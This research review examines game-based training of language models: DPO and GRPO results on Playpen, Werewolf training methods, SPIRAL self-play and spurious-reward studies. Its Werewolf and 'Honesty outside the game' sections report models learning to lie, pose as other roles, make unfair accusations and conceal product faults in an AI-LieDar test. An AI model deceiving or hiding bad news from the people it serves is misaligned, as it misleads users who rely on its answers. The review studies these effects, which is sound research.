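The turn pair wrongly labels "light" as better than "melon". The real mistake, "sight", produces no turn pair because the histories already differ by the sixth guess. The method assumes that every turn of a successful game was good, and Horst and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when a dialogue contains corrections or clarifications. Playing several games from each fifth guess, as in the Nim trials, would expose the error.

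Some games in the archive succeeded without good play. In about 53% of the successful reference games from older versions of the benchmark, the first player described the target as "Filled as T". The models had copied this phrase from an example in the prompt, and no other grid in the data was shaped like a T. The partner chose among three grids, so it could succeed a third of the time by guessing. The researchers discarded these older records.

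For comparison, they also trained the smaller model with GRPO, which learns from scored attempts at the same task. The model played each of 686 instances eight times per pass. Its reward came from the game's scoring rule and was zero for games it caused to abort. A fixed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, played the partner, so this wasn't self-play either. The researchers considered training both roles at once impractical because every update would also change the partner. The model therefore practised only one role in each two-player game, such as guesser in Taboo, but played both in the tests.

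### What DPO undid

The tests used new instances of the training games as well as the seven unseen games. The last column is the average of two general tests, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard:

| Training | Trained games | Unseen games | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8B model:** none | 19.39 | 24.58 | 41.86 |
| Cloning | 40.11 | 22.53 | 29.95 |
| Cloning, then dialogue DPO | 32.33 | 19.50 | 26.57 |
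| Cloning, then turn DPO | 33.29 | 20.96 | 28.97 |
| GRPO | 24.89 | 33.92 | 41.52 |
| Cloning, then GRPO | 24.30 | 31.81 | 42.82 |
| **70B model:** none | 37.24 | 47.37 | 60.56 |
| Cloning | 53.60 | 54.40 | 44.91 |
| Cloning, then dialogue DPO | 36.92 | 45.46 | 38.78 |
| Cloning, then turn DPO | 38.68 | 50.65 | 44.86 |

Cloning doubled the smaller model's score on the trained games, and DPO then removed about a third of that gain. On the 70-billion-parameter model, cloning raised the score on the trained games by 16.4 points. DPO on dialogue pairs erased the whole gain, and DPO on turn pairs left only 1.4 points of it. The researchers didn't run GRPO on this model because it would have cost too much.

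Dialogue DPO mainly made the larger model worse at following the rules. In the games it was trained on, the share it played validly fell from 81.57% to 52.44%, while quality in those valid games rose from 65.71 to 70.41. After turn DPO, the smaller model played slightly more games validly, but its quality fell from 56.91 to 46.29. Wrong labels on individual moves could produce that pattern.

Some of the averages depend heavily on one game, Wordle with a critic. The percentages for this game are consistent with 30 test games, of which the untrained model completed two and won one, while the GRPO model completed one and won it. The quality score was therefore 50 for the untrained model and 100 for the GRPO model. If both had scored 50, GRPO's score on the trained games would have been about 20.1, barely above the untrained model's 19.39.

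GRPO's gain on unseen games is also uneven. In a map game that requires the player to draw a graph in a strict format, the share of valid games rose by 58 percentage points. On the other six unseen games, the score rose only from about 27 to 30. These are rough calculations, because the published changes for each game don't quite add up to the published averages.

Dialogue DPO's drop in score on unseen games depends just as much on MatchIt, where the share of valid games fell from 97.5% to 27.5%. On the other six games, the score by the same calculation rises from about 17 after cloning to 22 after DPO, compared with 20 for the untrained model. The evidence that dialogue pairs harm transfer is therefore weaker than it appears from the overall scores.

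Cloning caused most of the loss on general questions, and all of the loss from cloning was on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The smaller model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 43.35 to 13.16, while its BIG-Bench Hard score rose from 40.37 to 46.75. DPO then lowered the MMLU-Pro score a little further, to 9.28 with dialogue pairs and 11.13 with turn pairs.

The model probably still knew the material. When the researchers trained it on simple instructions before cloning, it scored 1.70 on MMLU-Pro. Guessing would give roughly 10% on questions with ten options, so the test program probably couldn't read many of the model's answers. GRPO after cloning also brought the score back to 41.55, although the games teach very little academic knowledge.

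### Why DPO may have failed

Horst and colleagues suspect likelihood displacement, in which the DPO loss falls but the preferred responses become less probable (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024, *Unintentional Unalignment*). Suppose a model gives the winning clue a probability of 0.6, the losing clue 0.3 and all other replies combined 0.1. After training, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.03 and 0.67. The winner was twice as probable as the loser and is now ten times as probable, so at $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616. But the model now usually writes something else, which could be another good clue or a message that breaks the rules.

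This can happen even with one prompt and one-word answers. When Razin and colleagues trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. In another test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over other refusals, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Their analysis predicts more displacement when the model represents the two responses similarly, and removing such pairs prevented the loss of refusals. Two clues for the same word in the same format might well be similar enough to cause displacement.

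*Playpen* doesn't report the probabilities of winning responses, so we can't tell whether they fell. Displacement could affect new games, since *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as training data. But displacement alone can't explain why GRPO did better, because *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers sometimes gain almost no probability, or lose some, under GRPO too. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes the same problem in models that use tools over several turns.

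Overfitting is another possibility. The DPO models had the highest proportion of errors involving invented content or lost context, which Horst and colleagues see as a possible sign of overfitting. A model that had memorized particular target words would do badly on new ones, even in a familiar game. However, the researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out examples, which should have limited the problem. Scores on the training instances would help settle the question, but the published results cover only new instances.

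The most important difference may be where the games came from. DPO used other models' games, while GRPO used the model's own. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated new responses during training:

| Training | MATH500, % correct | AlpacaEval, % of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
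| DPO, responses generated once | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new responses every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, new responses every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a reference model. DPO matched or beat GRPO when both used fresh responses, so the DPO loss doesn't seem to be the main problem. The DPO run without fresh responses, which used the model's own earlier answers, still improved the model, while DPO in *Playpen* made its models worse. Old data alone is therefore unlikely to fully explain the decline in *Playpen*. Other models' games, wrong turn labels or both may have contributed.

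The source of the data may also explain the loss on general questions. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own responses preserved its earlier abilities better than supervised training did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes this mainly to the data rather than the choice of algorithm. Supervised training on answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, but regenerating the answers between rounds largely prevented it.

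*Playpen* can't isolate this effect, because GRPO used a learning rate 200 times smaller than cloning did and adjusted fewer parts of the network. The researchers also ran DPO on a version of the cloned model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. In a preliminary test, merging the cloning updates into a compressed model cut the clemscore from 46.82 to 30.14 before any DPO. They avoided that merging method, but compression may still account for some of the damage they attribute to DPO.

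A better experiment would start from the same cloned model and keep the game instances, partner, learning rate and number of games the same. Three comparisons would then separate the main explanations:

| Comparison | Cause if the second does better |
|---|---|
| DPO on other models' games or on the model's own | Data from other models |
| DPO on the model's own games, generated once or repeatedly | Outdated data |
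| DPO or GRPO on the same repeatedly generated games | The DPO loss or its use of pairs |

Tracking the probability of winning responses in each run would reveal displacement, and testing on both old and new instances would reveal overfitting.

### Follow-up work in 2026

LM Playschool, a competition based on Playpen, invited researchers in 2026 to improve language models through interaction. Two entries tested smaller parts of the problem with Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. Their development scores come from only 67 games, so differences of a few points could be noise.

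In *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, Li (2026) raised the model's score from 13.05 to 43.85 by cloning successful games. DPO on 3,973 whole-dialogue pairs then reduced it to 12.35, because the model began writing introductions before its moves and broke the required formats. When Li took the successful games only from six stronger models, the score after DPO was 25.76. The drop to 12.35 resembles the fall in valid games on Llama-3.1-70B and could be another case of displacement, but Li doesn't report the probabilities needed to confirm that.

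Li also made turn pairs that don't depend on who won. For each pair, a program took a valid Wordle guess and spoiled it, for example by repeating the previous guess or cutting the word to four letters. The original need not be a clever guess, only better than the spoiled copy. Training on 1,905 of these pairs raised the overall score, which covers 14 games, by 2.98 points in one evaluation and 1.49 in another, but play on ordinary Wordle got worse. The model stopped repeating guesses but began to use invalid words and to give its answer twice. The number of ordinary Wordle puzzles it played validly fell from two to none, out of three in the development set. A game with no valid attempts is left out of the quality average, so this failure removed Wordle's zero from that average and may account for part of the gain. A second set of 1,906 pairs, aimed at the new errors, brought the number of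 valid games back to two, but the model solved none of the three puzzles at any stage.

Li's tests of training on the model's own games were inconclusive. The model played Wordle with two alternative replies at each early turn, and Li paired the replies that led to the best and worst results. Training on these 77 pairs raised the score by 3.00 points in one evaluation and lowered it by 2.07 in the other. In a separate test, training a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 700 successful games by other models cut its score from 40.75 to 24.36. Training it on 303 of its own successful games gave a score of 35.06. Training on its own games seems to have done less harm, although the two datasets also differed in size.

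The competition results show that DPO after cloning can help. The DAIR team entered two versions of Qwen3.5-2B, one trained by cloning alone and one by cloning followed by DPO. The DPO version scored 50.75 on hidden instances of the competition's familiar games, compared with 46.57 for cloning alone. On unseen games it scored lower, 14.56 compared with 15.62. The two entries may have differed in other ways, so DPO may not account for all of the gain on familiar games.

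Single turns can also be useful without preference pairs. In *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, Huq and Madhyastha (2026) first trained a model to imitate whole successful games, which raised the share of valid games from 28.57% to 85.60%. They then did the same with individual turns, giving more weight to short, clean replies. Quality rose from 53.46 to 63.65, while the share of valid games changed little. The overall score rose from 45.76 with whole games to 53.32 with weighted turns, but only to 46.18 when all turns had equal weight. Since most weights were between 0.85 and 1, such a large difference between weighted and equally weighted turns needs confirmation beyond a single run. Weighting turns by the result of the game gave a lower score than favoring short, clean replies, at 51.06.

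Both entries improved much more on familiar games than on unseen ones. The final model from Huq and Madhyastha gained 32.85 points on hidden instances of familiar games and 6.53 on unseen games. Li's gained 27.76 and 4.16 points, and Wordle variants accounted for 82.5% of the improvements on unseen games.

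## Werewolf: labels in games with teams, hidden roles and lying

Up to six players share each result in Werewolf, a party game also known as Mafia, compared with two in cooperative Taboo. One side in Werewolf wins mainly by lying.

In the nine-player version, three players are secretly werewolves and six belong to the village. The werewolves know one another, but the villagers know only their own roles. Each night, the werewolves choose someone to kill, and three villagers use special powers. The Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, the Guard protects one player, and the Witch has one potion that saves the night's victim and another that kills. Each day, the survivors speak in turn and vote to eliminate someone. The village wins by eliminating every werewolf. The werewolves win by eliminating either all the ordinary villagers or all those with special powers.

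### One result for a whole team

*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a game that illustrates the credit-assignment problem. Experienced humans played the werewolves, and copies of a trained language model played the village team. On the first day, a werewolf falsely claimed to be the Seer. The Witch believed the claim, and the players voted out the real Seer. The village team realized its mistake the next day and went on to win. A trainer who labelled speeches by which team won would mark the Witch's support for the werewolf as good and the werewolf's successful lie as bad.

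The two sides may also have unequal chances. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a seven-player version with two werewolves. When the final model played both sides, the village won only 27% of games. Labels based on who won would therefore mark about three-quarters of the villagers' speeches as bad, however good they were.

A single speech also has little effect on the result. Suppose a good speech raises the village's chance of winning from 27% to 32%. In the kind of paired trial used in the Nim example, only 56% of the resulting pairs would favour the better speech, compared with 83% for Nim. Repeating the trial would help, but a position includes everything the players have said, so the same one rarely comes up twice.

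### Marks for single decisions

Ye and colleagues' method, Multi-agent KTO, marks each action, vote and speech as desirable or unacceptable and trains the model on these marks with KTO. It doesn't use the final result of the game.

Human experts did not mark these decisions one by one. Seventeen experienced players annotated 331 games with the reasons for their decisions, but the researchers used these records for behavioural cloning, before KTO began. The marks for KTO came from new games between models. An appendix describes the marking as manual, which seems to mean that the researchers wrote the criteria by hand. These are the main ones:

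| Decision | Basis for the mark | Desirable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night action | Written rules and true roles | Seer checks a werewolf; Witch saves the first night's victim | Witch poisons a villager; Guard protects a werewolf |
| Vote | Written rules and true roles | Villager helps vote out a werewolf | Villager helps vote out a villager, abstains or splits from the true Seer |
| Speech | The vote that follows | Werewolf survives the vote; villager receives no votes | Speaker is voted out |
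| Speech | Fact check by a model such as GPT-4o | No conflict with the observable facts | Conflict with those facts |

The rules for actions and votes depend on roles that the players can't see. The Seer has no information on the first night, and a random check finds a werewolf 37.5% of the time. The mark for that check depends entirely on luck, although luck should even out over many games.

The marks for speeches depend on the other players' reactions, which can also mislead. Under these criteria, the real Seer's speech in the published game would get a bad mark and the werewolf's false claim would get a good one. The fact check might not correct this, because it is meant to catch speeches that contradict the game's events, and a false claim to be the Seer may not contradict anything the players have seen.

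Even so, training on these marks worked better than training on results. Ye and colleagues trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on marks for single decisions and one on whole games labelled by who won. Against other models, the version trained on marks won an average of 54.5% of its games, and the version trained on results won 45.8%. The model that had only imitated human games averaged 49.6%, so training on results probably made the model worse.

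Multi-agent KTO also avoids pure self-play. The training games mixed GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and several fine-tuned open models, with roles assigned at random. For comparison, the researchers collected the same number of marked decisions, 20,000, from games in which the imitation model played only itself:

| Opponent | Win rate after self-play | Win rate after mixed play |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 62% | 52% |
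| GPT-4o | 44% | 63% |
| Agent with a separately trained decision policy | 29% | 45% |

Self-play taught the model to beat its training partner but left it weaker against the others, though self-play had produced the most useful data in the six board and betting games. Werewolf may need more varied partners because a player has to understand its teammates' speeches as well as its opponents'. Mixed play's advantage could also come partly from familiarity, since GPT-4o took part in the training games.

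### Results against models and people

The largest version, with 72 billion parameters, had an average win rate of 61.0%, compared with 54.6% for imitation alone and 49.6% for GPT-4o. Its best results were 88% against GPT-4o mini and 65% against GPT-4o, both of which had been in its training games. It beat the imitation model in 58% of games. If that match lasted 100 games, as the description suggests, the difference could be due to chance.

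Ye and colleagues also recruited 14 people who had each played more than 1,000 games. In 20 games against humans, the model won seven of ten as the werewolves and five of ten as the village. That is 60% overall, but with so few games the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. In another 30 games with mixed teams, the model won 61.8% and the humans averaged 54%.

The human players also judged whether each of the other players was a person or a machine. They were right about the model 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing, and right about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time. Imitation explains most of this difference, because the players were right about the imitation model only 53.0% of the time.

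The written rules may have taught the model fixed habits. Against GPT-4o, the imitation model's Witch saved the first night's victim in 58% of games. After KTO, the Witch did so in every game, which is the behavior the rule rewards. In the published game, the human werewolves attacked one of their own on the first night. The Witch saved that player, who then falsely claimed to be the Seer. The werewolves can safely use this trick if the Witch always uses the potion. Ye and colleagues defend the rule as the cautious choice, since the Witch can't know whether the victim is a werewolf.

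The researchers tested generalization by replacing the Guard with the Hunter, who can shoot another player when eliminated. The model's average win rate was 56.3%, barely above GPT-4o's 56.0%, but GPT-4o won 54% of the games they played against each other. The imitation model scored 50.7%. The Hunter was new only to the KTO stage, because 134 of the human games used for imitation already included the role.

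### Grouping speeches into strategies

Xu and colleagues' method, Latent Space Policy Optimization, still uses results but estimates the value of a type of speech over many games. It simplifies Werewolf by treating similar speeches as the same move. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct plays 1,000 games against itself. Whenever a player has to speak, the model writes three strategically different speeches, and the program picks one at random.
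2. Another model turns each speech into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering algorithm then groups similar speeches. In the first round, it forms three groups for werewolves and two for each other role. Every later round adds one group per role.
3. The groups replace free speech in a simplified game, where a player might choose "claim to be the Seer" instead of writing a sentence. An algorithm called counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) looks for a strong policy in this game.
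4. DPO trains the language model on pairs taken from the three speeches in step 1, using the values that CFR found for their groups. The new model then starts the next round.

CFR keeps a running total of the regret for each strategy:

$$R_t(a)=R_{t-1}(a)+u_t(a)-u_t$$

Here $u_t(a)$ is the expected reward for always choosing strategy $a$ in a given situation, and $u_t$ is the expected reward under the player's current policy. The next policy gives each strategy a probability proportional to its total regret, or zero if that total is negative. Suppose a werewolf's totals are 30 for posing as an ordinary villager, 10 for posing as the Seer and −50 for admitting its role. It will then pose as a villager 75% of the time and as the Seer 25% of the time.

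The method meets the need for matched situations, because all three speeches are possible replies at the same moment. Xu and colleagues write that DPO should prefer speeches with lower regret, but under their formula higher regret marks the better strategy. This is probably a mistake in the wording.

Each player gains 300 points for a win and loses 300 for a defeat. Players also earn smaller rewards, such as 5 points for surviving a round and 20 for voting correctly as a villager.

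Grouping also loses information, because every speech in a group gets the same value. DPO therefore can't learn to prefer a convincing false claim to a clumsy one in the same group. With only two to five groups per role, the groups can hardly capture details such as whom the speaker accuses.

Xu and colleagues tested each round's model in 100 games per side against the final model. They also tested four earlier types of agent, the best of which used reinforcement learning to choose among speeches that a fixed language model wrote:

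| Player | Win rate as werewolves | Win rate as village |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 54% | 18% |
| After round 2 | 63% | 23% |
| After round 3 | 73% | 27% |
| Best earlier agent | 69% | 25% |

The reported margins are between 8 and 13 points. The werewolves' improvement over three rounds is probably real, but the lead over the best earlier agent could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not test the model against people.

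### Can wins and losses be enough?

Later work disagrees on whether a model can learn these games from wins and losses alone. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained one player with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and then fell to about 0.38. Narrower rewards were more reliable. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for identifying the werewolves from a transcript raised its accuracy from about 0.46 to 0.65.

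He, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games. The model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won, then learned from game results with GRPO. It controlled one seat, with frozen copies of the imitation model as teammates and Gemma-3-27B as the opposing team. The program played each arrangement of seats and roles eight times and compared the results, so that a win from an easy role wouldn't be mistaken for good play. After 180 updates, or about 52,000 games, the win rate rose from 56.7% to 81.1%.

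The imitation stage and the large number of games may explain why this worked better than Zhang and colleagues' training. Transfer to three new hidden-role games was less dependable. The win rate on them rose from 39.7% to 54.4% in one run, but was only 38.1% after the same number of updates in a repeat. Self-play collapsed after about 90 updates, when the model began writing until it reached the length limit.

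### Deception as a trained skill

Training on correct labels can still teach a model to deceive, because werewolves win by hiding who they are. In Xu and colleagues' first round, one group of speeches had werewolves revealing their own role. With training, that group disappeared and new groups appeared in which werewolves posed as the Seer with invented findings, or defended a teammate by casting suspicion on someone else.

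Self-play with a simple reward for winning had a similar effect in *One Model, All Roles* (2026), where trained werewolves increasingly posed as members of the village. Werewolves that survived to the end did this in about 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier.

In He and colleagues' experiment, training changed the form of deception. The share of speeches in which hidden players accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22% after imitation to 34% after 180 updates and 40% after 240. Statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8% and then 7%. Other players can check a false statement against the record of the game, but an unfair accusation is harder to disprove.

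The hidden side's skill also seems to have been specific to the opponent. Across all six games, its win rate against Gemma-3-27B rose from 51.9% to 74.4% after 180 updates. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training, the win rate stayed at 37.5%. The opposing side improved against both models, so the ability to detect lies transferred better than the ability to lie.

### Honesty outside the game

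Few researchers have measured whether this training affects honesty in other settings. He and colleagues did so with AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product. They ran 290 dialogues at each stage:

| Training | Truthful | Partly lies | States falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Imitation of winning turns | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
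| 180 updates on game results | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| 240 updates on game results | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Learning from game results led the model to replace many outright lies with partial ones, in which it concealed the problem or gave an evasive answer. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly after the imitation stage. The shift toward partial lies resembles the one inside the games, where players came to make fewer claims that others could disprove.

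The evidence comes from only one model, with 4 billion parameters. A second language model both played the human and judged the answers. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on both sides of each game, so the results don't isolate the effect of playing the liar. The improvement after imitation may come from copying stronger models rather than from the games.

Ye and colleagues argue that bluffing in Werewolf is an accepted part of play, as in poker, and fundamentally different from deception in the real world. Their training method gives this argument some support, because the prompt tells a werewolf its role and its goal of misleading the others, so the model could learn to lie only when given such a prompt. AI-LieDar can't rule out that possibility, because it also gives the model a reason to conceal something. A stricter test would use ordinary questions where the model has nothing to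 gain from lying.

Other research suggests that the boundary might not hold. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), narrow training on antisocial traits increased the average number of deceptive lies on a separate task from 1.03 to 1.44. That training targeted antisocial behaviour directly and did not involve games. *Four Bridges* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested in a new game used deception, at an average rate of 73%. It speculates that models acquire these tendencies in training and may show them wherever the incentives are similar. If so, a role prompt would offer little protection when a real task, such as selling a faulty product, creates the same incentive.

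The frequency of lies may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that training on examples graded for deception made lies more successful without clearly making them more frequent. He and colleagues counted the types of answer the model gave, not how often it fooled the other party, so their test could have missed an increase in how often lies succeeded.

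## Tic-tac-toe, poker and trading: continuous self-play and its claimed benefit for mathematics

Playing simple games might teach a language model skills it can use on other tasks. In *SPIRAL*, first released in June 2025 and revised in 2026, Bo Liu and colleagues trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and a simple trading game, then tested them on mathematics and science. One model's average score rose by 10.5 points, although this training contained no mathematics problems. Researchers disagree about the cause of such gains, because a model can also score higher by learning to finish its answers and put them in the place the test program checks.

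### One model in both seats

The trading game gives each player a stock of wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. The players value these goods differently, so they have a reason to trade. They take turns making offers. A trade can leave both better off, but the outcome rule returns only a win, a loss or a draw, so for training purposes the game is zero-sum.

Each training step works as follows:

1. A program picks games from the three at random, and one model plays both sides. The prompt tells it which role it has. On every turn, it writes some reasoning and then a move.
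2. The outcome rule gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or 0 to both for a draw.
3. A policy-gradient algorithm updates the model on the turns of both players.
4. The updated model plays the next batch.

Unlike the Taboo method SPAG, SPIRAL updates the model after every batch of 128 samples and also learns from the losing turns. A full run of 400 steps takes about 25 hours on eight GPUs for a model with 4 billion parameters. SPIRAL gives the same score to every turn a player takes in a game, including all the reasoning text, regardless of which moves mattered.

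### A baseline for each game and role

When one model plays both sides, each decisive game gives it a win and a loss. If the first player usually wins, the algorithm mostly rewards whatever the model writes as first player and penalizes whatever it writes as second player. These errors cancel out over enough games, but they make each update noisier. A single baseline for both roles can't help, because the two results always add up to zero.

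Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average for each role in each game, a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation. After a game $G$ in which the player in role $p$ gets the result $R$, the update is

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p}+0.05\,R,\qquad A=R-b_{G,p}$$

where $b_{G,p}$ is the baseline and $A$ is the score for all of that player's turns. Every baseline starts at zero.

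At the end of the main run, the first player won 62.4% of self-play games and the second player 37.6%. Suppose these figures came from one game without draws. The first player's average result is then 0.624 − 0.376 = +0.248, and the second player's is −0.248. Once the baselines have settled at those values, the next game has these effects:

| Winner | First player's new baseline | First player's score | Second player's new baseline | Second player's score |
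|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | +0.286 | +0.714 | −0.286 | −0.714 |
| Second player | +0.186 | −1.186 | −0.186 | +1.186 |

The first player's average score is 0.624 × 0.714 − 0.376 × 1.186, which is zero apart from rounding, and so is the second player's. Moving first no longer raises a player's average score by itself, and a win by the second player counts for about two-thirds more than a win by the first player.

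Updating the baseline before subtracting it makes every score 5% smaller and has no other effect. The baseline's short memory matters more. The latest 14 games carry more than half of the weight in the average, so chance results in this example would typically move the baseline by about 0.16 in either direction.

### The collapse of reasoning text

Without these baselines, the model's reasoning text shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until it answered poker prompts with little more than the word "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%, and its general reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%. With the baselines, the text stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the general reasoning score rose from 40% to 47%. Liu and colleagues place this collapse within 100 steps in one passage, at about step 150 in another and after 200 steps in a third.

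They blame noisy updates. That is plausible, because the outcome rule uses only the move, so training favors keeping the reasoning text only if it helps win games often enough to make a detectable difference. But the first player had little advantage in the main run around then. It won 48.7% of self-play games at step 128 and 53.2% at step 256, so the average result for each role was within 0.07 of zero. Perhaps opposite advantages in different games cancelled out, or the run without baselines was less balanced. Win rates for each game and role in both runs would show how much the baselines had to correct.

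Self-play can also fail in the other direction. In the Werewolf experiments by He and colleagues, replies grew until they reached the length limit.

### Self-play against fixed opponents

Zhang and colleagues found that self-play was the best source of recorded games for their six board and betting games. Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for continuous training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker in separate runs against a random player, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player collapsed. On the eight tests described below, the model averaged 34.0 before training and 43.4 after self-play. It averaged 29.6 after training against Mistral and 33.4 after training against Gemini.

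The model trained against Gemini won none of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. The researchers take the rise against Gemini as evidence that the model was exploiting a fixed opponent's habits. However, any learner should improve against an opponent that never changes and stay near 50% against a recent copy of itself, so the win rates can't distinguish exploitation from skill. The test scores are better evidence, but they don't fit the researchers' statement that fixed opponents produced smaller gains, since neither model trained against a fixed opponent raised its average.

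### The scores in mathematics and science

Six of the eight tests are sets of mathematics problems, including MATH500 and the AIME competition papers from 2024 and 2025. The other two are GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro. For comparison, the researchers trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself:

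| Model | Untrained | Imitation | SPIRAL | Gain from SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | +10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 74.1 | 71.9 | 75.9 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | +1.4 |

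SPIRAL's lead over imitation on Qwen3-4B-Base is unlikely to be due to chance. Across three runs with different random seeds, SPIRAL averaged 44.5 and imitation 39.6, each give or take about half a point. Imitation still scored 39.7 with twice as many expert games.

Still, imitation alone gained 5.7 points on the smaller Qwen model, compared with 10.5 for SPIRAL, and 6.6 on the larger one, compared with 10.1. A model can therefore gain a good deal from reading games without playing any. The difference isn't a limit on what self-play can produce, because SPIRAL started from the untrained model rather than the imitation model.

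Liu and colleagues also argue that the three games teach complementary skills: spatial reasoning from tic-tac-toe, probability from poker and optimization from trading. The scores support this only weakly. On Qwen3-4B-Base, training on Kuhn Poker alone gave a score of 43.4, compared with 41.3 for tic-tac-toe and 40.0 for trading. Training on tic-tac-toe and poker together gave 41.3, 2.1 points less than poker alone, and training on all three games beat poker alone by only 1.1 points.

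Reinforcement learning on about 12,000 mathematics problems raised the same model from 34.0 to 46.0. SPIRAL followed by mathematics training reached 46.5, and the reverse order reached 47.9. SPIRAL alone added 10.5 points and mathematics training alone added 12.0, so if they taught separate skills, combining them should have added far more than 13.9. This suggests that both kinds of training mostly bring out the same ability. A limit on what a 4-billion-parameter model can do might also explain the small combined gain, but the tests themselves still had room for higher scores, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 49.6 with SPIRAL alone.

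### Gains from almost any reward

Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally rewards a model when a program marks its answer correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave rewards at random instead. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

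*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the basic result. Both random rewards and rewards for wrong answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it. The instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model also gained little. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement may be partly due to a low starting score. The official chat template made the untrained Qwen models do much worse, so their measured accuracy before training probably understated what they could do.

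The proposed explanations all involve what the model learned earlier. One is contamination of the training data. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems don't overlap with Qwen's because Qwen's published sources don't list them, though such a list can't rule out copies from elsewhere on the web. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping, which limits the size of each training step, strengthens the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that clipping carries too little signal to explain the gains and mainly makes the model's choices less varied. It proposes instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models, which are therefore more likely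 to improve.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests the model's role more cleanly. It trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of main training and one from 5 billion tokens later, on exactly the same responses with the same random rewards. The results differed, so the number of good answers that happened to be rewarded can't be the whole explanation.

Another possible source of gains is the format of the answer. Test programs usually look for the final answer in a marked box, but a base model, which has only learned to continue text, often writes it in an ordinary sentence. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Lyu scored the same outputs twice, first with published test programs and then with a program that finds a stated answer in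 either place. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with the published programs but only 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82% of the reported gain came from the format.

On free-form mathematics, both models already boxed nearly all their answers, and the share was close to zero for programs that read only the boxed answer. It was also close to zero for a larger pair of models with 32 billion parameters. Lyu didn't test SPIRAL's models.

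### How well SPIRAL's controls answer the objection

Liu and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* and respond to it with their results from training against fixed opponents. They describe the games against a random player as a source of randomized rewards, and point out that this training collapsed. But those rewards weren't random, because a model that plays well still beats a random opponent more often than one that plays badly.

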